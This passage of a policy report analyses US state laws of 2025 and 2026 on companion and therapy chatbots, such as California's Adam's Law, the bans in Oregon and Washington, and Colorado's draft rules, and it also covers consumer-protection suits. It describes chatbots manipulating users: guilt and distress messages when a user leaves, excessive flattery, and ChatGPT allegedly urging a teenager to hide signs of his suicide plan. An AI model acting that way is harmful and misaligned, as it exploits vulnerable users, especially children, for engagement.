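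Connecticut adopted the bill's approach in 2026. Its law forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot can engage in listed harmful interactions, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Danny Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

### From rival ballot measures to Adam's Law

California voters can pass laws directly. Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure soon after the veto, and in December 2025 OpenAI proposed a rival one modelled on SB 243. They merged the two on 9 January 2026. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the combined measure would have required age assurance and independent audits, and banned simulated romance with minors. CalMatters (2026) reported that it left out Common Sense Media's earlier proposal to keep minors off chatbots capable of erotic talk.

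Other child-safety groups opposed the deal. In March, a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue and that companies should not write their own rules. Another critic told LAist that if voters approved the measure, the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change it, making it hard to respond to new dangers. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then halted the campaign, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

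The legislature adopted much of the framework in SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) called the bill an important step but opposed it unless amended. A start-up group complained of disproportionate costs. OpenAI supported the final version, according to Colin Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. He also signed a temporary ban on toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, according to Jocelyn Wiener's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026).

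Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but no longer lets operators avoid duties by not knowing a user's age. Operators must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. They would normally determine age from a signal sent by the phone's operating system or app store. From 1 July 2027, they must also assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot.

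By default, a child may use a chatbot for no more than one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, without push notifications or memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a long list of behaviours, including:

- simulating romantic interest in the child
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
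- praising or flattering the child excessively
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often

The list covers much of the conduct that AB 1064 targeted, but an operator that took reasonable precautions can defend itself even if those precautions sometimes fail. This change addresses Newsom's main objection. It also requires judges to decide which precautions are reasonable for something as hard to measure as excessive praise. The trial by Kirk and colleagues more strongly supports the limits on a chatbot's manner than the default limit on memory.

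When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the operator must either notify a linked parent, unless that could put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents, but the text allows the crisis-line connection instead. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and preserve the relevant records for at least three years. Those records could help families who need chat logs as evidence.

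Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over the crisis protocol, default settings and harmful outputs. There is no $1,000 minimum, and a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress. The girl in the earlier example could recover her $40,000, but not $200,000 for 200 missed reminders. Large operators need an independent audit by 2029, while those with revenue under $500 million have until 2032.

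The start dates in Adam's Law appear to leave a gap in the duties towards minors. The law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without giving a date, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule. Most of the replacement duties start six months later. In between, the state's companion laws would not require break reminders for minors or measures against sexually explicit content, though the crisis protocol for all users would remain. Padilla's SB 300, another bill to amend the same section, was before an Assembly committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026).

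### The laws on AI therapy

Professional licensing laws already aimed to keep unqualified people from treating patients, but they did not clearly cover software. The therapy laws extend that aim to software.

Utah allows these products but regulates them. Its law, in force since May 2025, covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist. It applies if the supplier claims that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user's first use, again when the user returns after a week away, and whenever the user asks. With some exceptions, the supplier may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or what they type, and it may not use their messages to target advertisements. The state can fine the supplier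 up to $2,500 per violation.

Nevada's law took effect in July 2025. It bars AI providers from claiming that a system can deliver professional mental or behavioural health care. It also bars them from offering a system specifically programmed to do what would count as professional practice if a person did it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing.

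Illinois went further in August 2025, barring anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law defines therapy to include services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health. A therapist may use AI for notes and other support, subject to conditions, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not purport to be therapy.

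Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont have since passed laws on mental health chatbots, as Tobey and colleagues report. Tennessee's law, in force since 1 July 2026, bars AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Some laws on false credentials cover professions other than therapy. Since January 2026, California's bans on falsely implying a health-care licence have applied to companies that develop or deploy AI. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also covers claims to be a dietitian or an attorney.

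### Where wellness ends and therapy begins

A hypothetical app advertises itself as "a calm friend for anxious days" and never calls itself a therapist. A woman tells it that she has had panic attacks since her divorce. The app prompts her to write down the thought that frightens her, list the evidence for and against it, and write a more balanced one. This is a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy that also appears in self-help books.

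| Law | What decides the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Would a reasonable person believe the app can help her manage a mental health condition? | Probably covered, so the app may operate but must disclose that it is AI and protect her data |
| Nevada | Did the company program the app specifically to do a professional's work? | Uncertain, though building in the exercise strengthens the state's case |
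| Illinois | Is the app a service to improve mental health, or self-help material? | Uncertain, with a serious risk that the app is illegal |
| Tennessee | Does the app present itself as a licensed professional? | Allowed |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Is the user a child, and is the chatbot attempting to treat her? | No effect for an adult; for a child, the company must take reasonable measures to prevent treatment |

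The result could change if the woman typed the same words into ChatGPT and received the same exercise, although her risk would be the same. Nevada would struggle to show that OpenAI had specifically programmed ChatGPT to practise therapy, and Illinois would have to show that a general-purpose chatbot offers therapy even though its maker does not advertise it. Laws that depend heavily on whether a chatbot is marketed or specially designed for therapy will therefore fail to protect many people who turn to AI for emotional support.

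These laws may also discourage safer products. A company that tests its chatbot as a treatment for depression and advertises the results comes under the strictest rules, while one that sells an untested "friend" may avoid them. Illinois apparently bars companies from offering the public a chatbot like Therabot unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy, and staff supervision like that in the Therabot trial may not be enough. After Illinois passed its law, the maker of the AI therapy app Ash blocked users there and complained that unregulated chatbots remained free to cause harm.

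Supporters can answer that one successful trial is little evidence about the many apps that have never had one. Licensing also makes someone accountable, since a state can discipline a therapist who ignores a suicidal patient. That argument is strongest for a chatbot that diagnoses illness or advises someone to stop medication, and weaker for one that offers the woman in the example a breathing exercise at two in the morning, when she may have no therapist to call.

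Adam's Law offers one way to reward testing. It lets a chatbot diagnose or treat a child if its maker designed it for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device, with federal health-privacy law also applying. A company with good evidence would then have a reason to call its product treatment. But FDA review takes time and money, and many companies may prefer to keep calling their products wellness apps.

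## The state laws of 2026 and how they treat emotional dependence

Ten states joined New York and California in regulating companion chatbots in 2026: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. All ten adopted the core of the 2025 laws, which require providers to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to maintain a crisis protocol. Most also added duties aimed at emotional dependence. In Washington, for example, a provider must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from acting hurt when a child wants to leave.

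### The ten laws compared

Tobey and colleagues found that most of these laws share a set of protections for minors. Providers must generally take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content, manipulative engagement features and emotional manipulation, and give parents some control over settings and screen time. The details vary. In the table, "common set" refers to these duties.

The Oregon and Washington rows follow the enacted texts of the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026). The Colorado row relies mainly on the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The other rows use Tobey and colleagues' comparison, with reminder intervals from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*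 (2026) and start dates for Idaho and Nebraska from Orrick.

| State | Chatbots covered | Reminders that the chatbot is AI | Extra duties towards minors | Crisis protocol | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Public services that primarily simulate human conversation | Every 3 hours | Estimate age; no rewards for engagement; measures against sexual content and simulated dependence | Referral, plus escalation for repeated or severe signs | 1 January 2027 |
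| Connecticut | Chatbots that simulate human conversation | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | No companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of listed harms | Also covers violence to others | 2027 |
| Georgia | Human-like chatbots that sustain a relationship | Every 3 hours | Common set; some age estimation | Also covers eating disorders; escalation | 2027 |
| Hawaii | Human-like chatbots that sustain a relationship, with no business exemption | Disclosure required | Common set | Evidence-based measurement of suicidal ideation | In force |
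| Idaho | Chatbots that simulate human conversation | Every 3 hours for minors | Common set | Referral | 1 July 2027 |
| Iowa | Chatbots that simulate human conversation | Every 3 hours | Common set | Referral | 2027 |
| Nebraska | Chatbots that simulate human conversation | Every 3 hours for minors | Common set | Referral | 1 July 2027 |
| Oregon | Systems designed to simulate a relationship, with three required features | Every 3 hours for minors | Bans on guilt messages, reward systems and simulated romance | Referral, plus further intervention if the talk continues | 1 January 2027 |
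| Rhode Island | Human-like chatbots that sustain a relationship | Every 3 hours | None | Also covers violence to others | 2027 |
| Washington | Human-like chatbots able to sustain a relationship | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | Ban on "manipulative engagement techniques", with eight examples | Also covers eating disorders | 1 January 2027 |

Published counts of these laws differ because they measure different things. Tobey and colleagues count twelve companion laws, the ten in the table plus the 2025 laws in New York and California. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, also reported twelve for the first half of 2026, but it named only eleven states. Its list included both 2025 laws and left out Hawaii, whose governor had not yet signed. JCOTS counts 16 by the end of July, but describes them sometimes as states and sometimes as bills. That figure covers chatbot laws in general,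 so it probably includes laws on therapy chatbots such as Tennessee's. None of the three counts includes California's Adam's Law, which was signed later, in September.

Enforcement also varies by state. Oregon lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and its statute gives the attorney general no specific role. Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice under its Consumer Protection Act, which both the attorney general and injured people can enforce. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) lists statutory damages for California and Washington, but the enacted laws provide them in California and Oregon, and LexBlog also notes that Washington's law has none.

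Families in Washington face another obstacle, because a private plaintiff under the state's Consumer Protection Act must show injury to "business or property". In *Ambach v. French* (2009), the state's Supreme Court held that personal injury does not qualify. Parents whose child died would probably have to sue for negligence or product liability instead. The chatbot statute could still help them, because Washington lets jurors consider the breach of a statute as evidence of negligence.

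In Colorado, each violation carries a $1,000 penalty with no cap on the total, according to Healthier Colorado (2026), which published the sponsors' praise for the bill. JCOTS lists attorney general enforcement among the features most of the state proposals share, but warns that attorneys general often lack the resources for their existing consumer-protection work.

### Bans on guilt, rewards and isolation

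According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), companies that comply with California's 2025 law can't assume they also comply with Oregon's and Washington's, because the California law has no comparable ban on manipulative techniques.

Washington's examples include "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete the account. In the same situations, Oregon requires reasonable measures against unsolicited messages of simulated distress and other attempts to "arouse guilt or sympathy in the user".

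These bans closely match some of the farewell tactics that De Freitas's team found in five of six companion apps, but they fit others less well. A chatbot that says it has a secret to share, or ignores the goodbye, expresses no distress. Yet curiosity was one of the things that kept people talking in the experiments. Washington also lists "statements designed to discourage taking breaks", which might cover a teasing message, but Oregon has no equivalent.

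Colorado has the simplest rule on rewards. A provider that knows a user is a minor may not give points or rewards to encourage engagement, so a badge for chatting seven days in a row would be illegal. Oregon's rule covers "a system of rewards or affirmations" meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time a minor spends with the chatbot. "Affirmations" could include compliments as well as badges. The rule also mentions rewards on a variable schedule, which arrive unpredictably, like a slot machine's payouts. Washington's law lists requests for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", but does not mention points.

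Washington's law has the most detailed language on isolation. It lists outputs designed to promote "isolation from family or friends" or "exclusive reliance on the AI companion chatbot for emotional support". It also lists encouraging minors to "withhold information from parents or other trusted adults", as ChatGPT allegedly did when it urged Adam Raine to hide signs of his plan. Colorado requires reasonable measures against responses that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". Colorado House Democrats say the dependence duty covers false claims to be human, romantic or sexual conversations, and role-play with a minor.

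Much of this language concerns chatbots that pretend to need the user. Oregon's law, for instance, refers to statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user". Restricting such statements is sensible, because early Replika users felt guilty about neglecting a chatbot that told them it was lonely. But users can also become dependent on a chatbot that never claims to need them. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm manner and personal conversations increased attachment. A chatbot that listens kindly to a girl's troubles every night, and lets her go when she says goodbye, might comply with all these bans while she comes to rely on it. Washington's ban on prompting minors to return for emotional support comes closer to addressing this problem, but she may return without being prompted.

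The bans in Colorado, Oregon and Washington also protect only minors, although the main trials found attachment in adults. A provider in those states may still let its chatbot beg a lonely adult not to leave, unless another law forbids it.

Oregon's wording is also weak because it lists simulated dependence among statements "that would lead a reasonable person to believe" they are talking with a human. A provider could argue that "I'd be lost without you" misleads nobody if an on-screen notice identifies the speaker as AI. A child's lawyer could reply that the legislature listed such statements because it considered them misleading. The separate ban on guilt messages avoids this argument because it does not depend on what the user believes.

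### How compliance could be proved

Rewards are the easiest to check. An investigator can open an account as a 15-year-old, use it for a week and record any badges or points. In Oregon the plaintiff would also have to prove the purpose of the reward system, probably from internal documents. A report that recommended daily badges because they lengthened teenagers' sessions would be strong evidence.

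To test for guilt messages, an investigator could repeat the method De Freitas's team used, saying goodbye to a chatbot 200 times and sorting the replies by hand. This would expose a chatbot that often sends guilt messages, but it could miss one that rarely does. If 1% of goodbyes produced a guilt message, the chance of seeing none in 200 independent attempts would be 0.99^200, or about 13%. At that rate, the chatbot would still send 10,000 guilt messages for every million goodbyes.

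Even if the rate were proven, a judge deciding whether the provider took reasonable measures would also want to know whether it had looked for the problem, what it had changed and whether it could have done more at acceptable cost. A plaintiff could point to Flourish, the one app in that study that used none of the tactics.

Washington's ban on "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" will be much harder to apply. Reviewers may disagree about what is excessive, as OpenAI's clinicians often did when they judged replies to people in distress. The word "designed" is also difficult to apply, because training on users' approval can produce flattery that no one intended. JCOTS notes that design features can cause harm without deliberate intent. A provider would have a weaker defence if it measured the flattery, found that it brought teenagers back and kept it for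 that reason.

Neither Oregon nor Washington requires providers to find out whether users become dependent. A Virginia bill, SB 796, would have required large operators to identify users who were developing emotional dependence and to reduce the risk. Providers could ask users how they feel when conversations end, as Kirk and colleagues did, or look for signs such as a sharp rise in late-night use. Either method would produce false alarms, and the second would mean monitoring private conversations closely. Without some check of this kind, a provider could eliminate every forbidden message and no one would know whether fewer children had become dependent.

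### "Reasonable measures" and Connecticut's stricter test

Under most of the 2026 laws, compliance depends on what the provider did to prevent harm. Connecticut's law, like the California bill that Newsom vetoed, focuses mainly on the chatbot's capabilities. It bars providers from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" listed harmful interactions. According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut's list is longer than those in other states and includes "offering mental health services", with narrow exceptions.

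Suppose a provider runs 100,000 test conversations and finds 20 replies of a kind that both Washington and Connecticut try to prevent. It retrains the chatbot, adds a filter and keeps testing. In Washington, its records would support the defence that it took reasonable measures, but in Connecticut they could show that it foresaw more such replies. The Connecticut test could therefore discourage companies from testing thoroughly or publishing what they find.

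A provider could not safely rely on ignorance, however, because outside researchers such as Liao and colleagues have published evidence of failures by even the safest chatbots. Some of these failures would not be on Connecticut's list, but a provider could hardly claim that all of them were unforeseeable.

An advantage of Connecticut's approach is that investigators could rely on the chatbot's behaviour instead of reconstructing years of decisions about training and filters. It also makes the provider, which profits from the chatbot, responsible for failures that careful engineering did not prevent. However, some teenagers who benefit from these products may lose access, because excluding minors may be the safest way to comply. A court could relax the test by excusing very rare failures, but it would then have to decide how much prevention is enough, as courts in the other states must.

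### Colorado's proposed rules

Colorado is the only one of these states to have proposed detailed guidance on what is enough to comply. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's Chatbot Safety Act on 29 May 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). On 11 August the attorney general's department, the Colorado Department of Law, released its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). The act did not require the attorney general to write rules on chatbots, as the law firm Seyfarth notes.

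The act requires "technically feasible measures" against certain sexual content and "reasonable measures" against simulated dependence and isolation. According to Tobey and colleagues, the attorney general would consider under the proposed rules what safeguards were available, how well they worked, and how thoroughly the provider tested, monitored, corrected and documented its product. A provider that kept no records would struggle to defend itself even if its chatbot behaved fairly well.

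Several definitions would also make the duties stricter or clearer:

- A continuous interaction "regularly persists regardless of temporary pauses in activity" and can extend across several conversations or characters. A boy who talks with one character for two hours, eats dinner and talks with another for an hour could therefore be due a three-hour reminder. The draft does not say how long a temporary pause can last.
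- "Repeated or severe crisis indicators", which trigger escalation, are signs of suicidal or self-harm risk that recur or that an evidence-based method rates as more serious.
- An evidence-based method must have scientific support for its sensitivity (the share of people at risk whom it detects) and its specificity (the share of other people whom it correctly leaves alone).

The examples of evidence-based methods include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the ninth question of a common depression questionnaire, which asks how often a person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. People normally answer these questions directly. A chatbot could ask them, but software that infers risk from ordinary conversation would need its own validation. The rules don't specify how much a conversation may differ from the original questionnaire before the evidence supporting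 the questionnaire stops applying.

The draft also requires plain-language notices that take account of users' vulnerabilities, and it sorts users into age groups. One group ends just before 25 and the next covers people "over twenty-five", so a user aged exactly 25 belongs to neither.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing on the proposed rules for 26 October 2026, the day the comment period ended. The rules would take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the act. Providers must comply with the act from that day whether or not the rules are final.

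### One conversation in four states

Suppose all four laws below are in force. At seven in the evening, a 15-year-old opens a general-purpose chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. Her account gives a false birth date that makes her 19, but she asks for help with ninth-grade algebra before talking about her friends. At midnight she writes that she wants to die. The length of the conversation adds to the danger, because Moore and colleagues found that chatbots more often failed to discourage self-harm when they had hundreds of earlier messages to process.

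**Oregon's** law might not protect her at all. Its definition requires the same three features as New York's, including unprompted emotional questions, so the provider could argue that it designed a general tool and that the girl raised the emotional subjects herself.

If the statute does apply, her request for help with ninth-grade algebra triggers Oregon's duties towards minors, which begin when an operator "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is a minor. The chatbot should then have reminded her at ten o'clock to take a break. At midnight it must give her the contact details and a link for the 988 crisis line, or for a youth line if the provider has identified her as under 25. Even the false birth date would qualify her for the youth line. If she keeps saying she wants to die, the protocol must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. She could sue if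 a violation injured her.

**Washington** almost certainly covers the chatbot, because its definition includes any system with human-like responses that can sustain a relationship. But the duties towards minors apply only if the provider has actual knowledge of her age or the chatbot is directed to minors. The provider could cite the false birth date and argue that it owed her only the adult notices, at seven and ten o'clock. If it knew she was 15, it had to notify her every hour and take reasonable measures against the manipulative techniques. In either case, it must refer her to a crisis service and try to prevent replies that encourage or describe self-harm. Washington does not expressly require a second step if she ignores the referral.

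**Colorado's** law covers the chatbot if it "primarily simulates human conversation". The provider cannot accept the birth date she gave if commercially reasonable methods would have shown that she was probably a minor. A three-hour reminder was due at ten o'clock, and under the proposed rules, opening a new conversation would not have restarted the three-hour period.

The provider must refer her to help, but one statement may not be enough to trigger escalation. On the Columbia scale, a wish to be dead is the mildest level of suicidal ideation, below thinking about a method, intending to act or having a plan. A careful protocol would therefore ask a follow-up question as well as display a hotline number. If she repeats the statement or describes a plan, the duty to escalate would apply.

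In Connecticut, it may be illegal to offer a user the chatbot at all if the provider could foresee that it was capable of the listed harms. The chatbot must refer the user to crisis services, and minors must receive hourly reminders. But if it tries to counsel the user through the night, it might be "offering mental health services", which is one of the listed harms. A provider might respond by making the chatbot give a hotline number and end the conversation. This would cut some suicidal users off from conversations that were helping them and others from conversations that were making them worse.

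Neither Oregon nor Washington requires the provider to alert her parents or the emergency services. Virginia's SB 796 would have required operators to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours of a mental health crisis, but that could be too late for someone who intends to act that night.

### Lobbying over which products to cover

Industry lobbying also focuses mainly on whether chatbots like the girl's count as companions. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All resembled Oregon's law, but with changes that helped companies. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have included products from Google and Meta. The bills also limited private lawsuits and applied the duties towards minors only when a provider had fairly clear knowledge of a user's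 age.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona and proposed changes at a hearing in Hawaii. The bills' similar wording suggests coordination but does not show who drafted them. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Hawaii's bill required disclosures when a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Chamber of Progress argued that even this standard could force companies to verify ages or collect excessive data. Responding to the broader effort, Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance said such laws would be "cementing the status quo" while legislators believed they had fixed the problem.

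In September, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were still trying to exempt some of their key products. Google supports some restrictions, but it could still lobby over which of its products they cover. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for a federal ban on gamified rewards for minors, notices that chatbots are not sentient, and a procedure that pauses conversations about self-harm and directs users to help.

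Some of the bills changed or failed after March. Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill, while Nebraska passed its Conversational AI Safety Act through a different bill from the one Transformer had examined. In Colorado, a Senate committee narrowed the exemption for embedded chatbots. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* exempted a feature inside other software only if its makers had not designed it for emotional companionship or dependence, and if it was not itself a conversational AI service or part of a social media platform. A chatbot inside Instagram would therefore not qualify. For a chatbot inside a search engine, the result could depend on whether its main function is conversation or finding information.

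Some parents still thought Colorado's bill was too weak. A mother whose daughter had died by suicide renewed her call for a veto as the Senate passed it 24 to 11, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor, called the bill "an important first step", as quoted in the Kiowa County Press article *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids*.

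During the rulemaking, NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked Colorado to exclude general-purpose productivity tools, arguing that the act was mainly concerned with companion-style services. Seyfarth reads the act as aimed at general-purpose consumer chatbots. Seyfarth's reading fits the statute's wording better for a product like ChatGPT, which the public uses mainly through conversation. NetChoice has a stronger case for excluding customer-service software. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* makes a similar point about Oregon and Washington, under whose laws a service bot that remembers customers and personalises its replies may be hard to classify.

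### Virginia's proposal to regulate features

JCOTS rejects defining companion chatbots as a separate product. It studied the question after Virginia legislators sent it two bills. HB 635 would have banned companion chatbots for minors if they were capable of certain harms, much as Connecticut did. SB 796 used a broader definition that could cover general-purpose chatbots, but despite its title it contained no specific protections for minors.

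JCOTS reasons that all these products use similar language models and that designers can add the same risky features to any of them. But in a study JCOTS cites of simulated adolescent crises, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. They also gave specific referrals in 73.3% of cases, compared with 11.1% for companion chatbots. A legislature could reasonably cover both groups and still inspect companion apps first.

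JCOTS recommends covering all chatbots and granting exemptions for low risk instead of business purpose. A provider could earn one by passing a risk assessment or by removing risky features, such as memory between conversations. Its proposals include:

- for every user, an easy exit from conversations and a break reminder every two hours
- a default version of the chatbot with limited flattery, little human-like behaviour and no romance or sex
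- an account requirement for anyone who wants more intimate features, which would be off by default for minors
- risk assessments and reports of harmful incidents to the state's behavioural health department
- a review of the collected data after one year

This approach fits the evidence on dependence better than a ban on guilt messages alone, because it also covers a chatbot's general manner. It protects adults without forbidding them a companion. The proposal to exempt chatbots that users cannot talk with for more than three hours at a stretch is weaker, because a teenager could spend two hours every night with an exempt chatbot and still become dependent on it.

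The consumer group Public Citizen likewise wants to regulate features in any chatbot. Its model law defines restricted features to include simulated feelings, simulated relationships and "companionship nudging", meaning prompts to return for emotional support. A legislature could adopt this definition without deciding whether ChatGPT is a companion, but it would have to decide whether polite phrases such as "I'm glad that helped" count as simulated feelings.

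### Criticism of bans and patchwork rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, D.C., favours narrower laws. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, accepts that suicides and violence linked to chatbots show a need for regulation, but argues that states are copying poor social media policies. Ambrose advises against bans for all minors, age checks for every user, time limits and the "addiction" narrative. Bans would take away the benefits of chatbots, and age checks would make companies collect more personal information from adults as well as children.

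Ambrose proposes that Congress require phones and computers to include a "child flag", a setting that parents could switch on once to signal to apps that the user is a minor. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block underage users from that content. The flag would require less data than asking everyone for an identity document, but it would not help the girl in the example if her parents had never switched it on. Adam's Law uses a similar signal but also protects users whose age the provider has not determined.

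The objection to the addiction narrative has some support, since researchers have not established a distinct addiction to chatbots. But legislators can restrict messages that make a child feel guilty for logging off without calling dependence an addiction. Ambrose's advice not to "scapegoat sycophancy" is harder to defend, because experiments have found that flattering chatbots can make people less satisfied with their human relationships.

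Ambrose also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children. MultiState sees more agreement than conflict among the laws that passed. MultiState is right about reminders, because a provider could meet every interval in the table by notifying minors every hour and adults every three hours. Differences in scope and in the rules for minors are harder to reconcile. A provider offering teenagers the same chatbot in all ten states would have to satisfy Connecticut's test, even if its safeguards were reasonable everywhere else.

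## September 2025 to late 2026: regulators use consumer-protection law

Most of the 2026 chatbot statutes had not yet taken effect when states began suing providers. State attorneys general relied mainly on laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, which legislatures had passed decades before companion apps existed. By early December 2026, at least nine states had sued OpenAI and one had sued Character.AI, whose parent company was bankrupt and trying to sell the app.

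### How a ban on deception becomes a safety duty

General consumer-protection laws can require companies to make their chatbots safe, even though they don't list the safeguards a chatbot needs. A company breaks these laws if it makes false claims about safety or sells a product that does unjustified harm.

Under the FTC's test, which many states follow, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. When a company aims a claim at children, the FTC considers how a child would understand it. Suppose a provider tells parents that its filter blocks sexual conversations with under-18s, but its staff know that the filter fails one test in ten. The provider can fix the filter or stop making the claim, but it will probably have to fix the filter if it wants parents to trust the product.

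Vague claims are harder to challenge because courts often treat a slogan such as "we put safety first" as opinion that nobody can test. A provider can also cite published warnings about its failures in its defense, though few parents read technical reports.

A practice can be unfair even if the company has made no claims. In 1984 the FTC found that International Harvester had acted unfairly, though not deceptively, by failing to warn farmers properly that hot fuel could spray from its tractors when they loosened the fuel cap. The failure was unfair because the injuries were severe, farmers could not avoid a danger they did not know about, and a better warning would have cost little.

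A state could make a similar argument about a companion app that begs a 13-year-old not to log off. The provider would cite the comfort its characters give lonely users, since benefits count in its favour. The state could answer that it is challenging the begging, and that the wellness app Flourish offered company without it.

### What a state has to prove

A state's case differs from a wrongful-death suit at almost every step.

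| | Family's wrongful-death suit | State's consumer-protection suit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The death of a particular person | For deception, none is usually needed; for unfairness, substantial injury that has happened or is likely |
| Causation | The provider's wrong contributed to that death | The claim was likely to mislead, or the practice was likely to injure consumers |
| Main evidence | Chat logs, medical history and experts | Advertisements, internal tests, complaints and investigators' test accounts |
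| Likely defences | The suicide broke the chain of causation, or the user misused the product | The claim was true or too vague, or the benefits outweigh the harm |
| Result | Damages for the family | Court orders, penalties for the state and sometimes refunds |

Iowa's consumer-protection statute makes it easier for the state to obtain a court order or refunds, because the state generally does not have to prove that anyone relied on a false claim, that anyone suffered damage or that the company meant to deceive. The main exception is for cases about concealed facts, in which the state must show that the company intended people to rely on the omission.

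A state could, for example, compare what OpenAI told parents in the summer of 2025 with GPT-5's 27% score on the company's own test of conversations about psychosis and mania. OpenAI would reply that it had deliberately chosen hard cases for the test. The dispute would then be about what the company knew and said, so nobody would have to reconstruct a teenager's last weeks. Section 230 would also give OpenAI little protection, because OpenAI made the safety claims itself.

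Unfairness claims still depend on evidence of harm. The trials described earlier found that a warm manner increases attachment but found no average effect on depression or loneliness. A state would therefore have to rely more on rare, severe injuries, which can count as substantial even if most users are unharmed. A win for the state would not establish that a chatbot caused any particular death, so bereaved families would still have to bring their own cases.

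### The Federal Trade Commission's information orders

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they make and monitor companion chatbots. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written reports about a company's business without first suspecting a violation. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Instagram's parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, which makes Grok. The FTC asked how the companies:

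- make money from user engagement
- process what users type and generate replies
- develop and approve characters
- test for harm before and after release, and reduce it, especially for children
- tell users and parents about features, risks and data collection
- enforce age limits and other rules
- use or share personal information from conversations

The answers could fill a large gap in the evidence, because only the providers know how often their safeguards fail in ordinary use and whether they kept a feature after learning it harmed people.

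The FTC did not send orders to Luka or Chai, two of the oldest companion app companies. Advocacy groups had complained to the FTC in January 2025 that Luka marketed Replika deceptively. The FTC chose mostly large technology companies, so its orders covered the products that most teenagers use, but it may learn less about apps built around romance.

Also in January 2025, the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department, citing risks to young users. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected that the case relied on a misreading of the FTC Act and conflicted with the First Amendment. He became chairman days later, and the FTC issued the information orders under his leadership. The orders let the agency study these products without yet deciding whether they broke the law.

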